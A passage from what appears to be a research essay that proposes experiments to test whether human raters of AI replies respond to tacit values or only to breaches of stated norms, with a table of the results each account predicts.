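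A weaker preference could also mean that reflection removed a bias. Someone who has to justify picking the longer reply may notice that length was its only advantage. So the researchers need to know which reply experienced people prefer. If having to give reasons moves raters away from that reply, even when the two replies are equally long, the raters have probably lost something worthwhile.

Asking questions can also make people notice what they would otherwise have missed. Shanks and St. John describe a study in which people saw pictures in pairs. On a later test, they seemed aware of 18% of the pairings, but of 77% if the experimenters had also asked about them during learning. Asking for reasons might similarly draw a rater's attention to the fact that only one reply mentions the dog, and so strengthen the preference. That result could also fit the recognition account, so its defenders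 should say beforehand which way they expect the preference to change.

Existing datasets don't help much. The raters for *DramaGrow* and Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference had to give reasons for their preferences, so neither dataset has a comparison group that chose without giving reasons.

### Results that would count against each account

The table sets out what each account predicts, together with the most likely way of getting a misleading result in favour of recognition.

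| Design | Recognition account | Norm-breach account | Possible false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross stated norms with a tacit value | Between compliant replies, raters favour the one that honours the value | Compliant replies split the votes evenly | A surface cue remains |
| 2. Vary the guidelines | The preference survives irrelevant guidelines | Guidelines matter where a reply breaks them; other pairs split evenly | Raters ignore the guidelines |
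| 3. Remove a merit or add a fault | Raters also penalize missing merits and faults that no guideline describes | Added faults cost more, mainly those that break stated norms | Length changes with the content |
| 4. Pass on written criteria | Learning from examples beats the criteria | Criteria predict choices almost as well as the rater's consistency allows | The interview was poor |
| 5. Ask for reasons | The preference between compliant replies weakens | Choices barely change | Reflection removes a bias |

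The recognition account would be doubtful if ordinary raters split evenly between compliant replies that experienced people reliably tell apart, because most feedback comes from ordinary users and paid raters. Experienced people's comparisons might still be worth collecting. The account would also be weaker if criteria drawn out by a good interviewer predicted raters' choices as well as examples did.

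The norm-breach account would be hard to defend if ordinary raters without guidelines clearly preferred the reply that honours the tacit value, still did so after researchers removed every surface cue they could think of, and could not pass the preference on in words. Its defenders might still point to published advice that the losing reply had broken, such as a condolence guide's warning against canned phrases. To prevent this, they should list the relevant norms before anyone sees the results, and an AI judge should use that list to predict the raters' choices. Defenders of the recognition account should approve the pairs of replies in advance, so that they cannot respond to an even split by claiming that the replies never differed in the value.

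A mixed result is quite possible. Raters might favour the more tactful of two compliant replies but usually reject a tactful reply that breaks a norm, like the rater with weights of 2 and 0.5 in the two-attribute model. Each account would then be right about some pairs. The share of pairs each account got right would also change as models improved, because models that broke stated norms less often would produce more pairs in which both replies complied.

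The designs could also support different accounts. Raters might show a clear preference in Design 1 that they had never put into words, and a good interviewer might then help them state criteria that predict it as well as examples do. In that case, the recognition account would be right that people respond to more than they have stated, but wrong that only comparisons can convey it.
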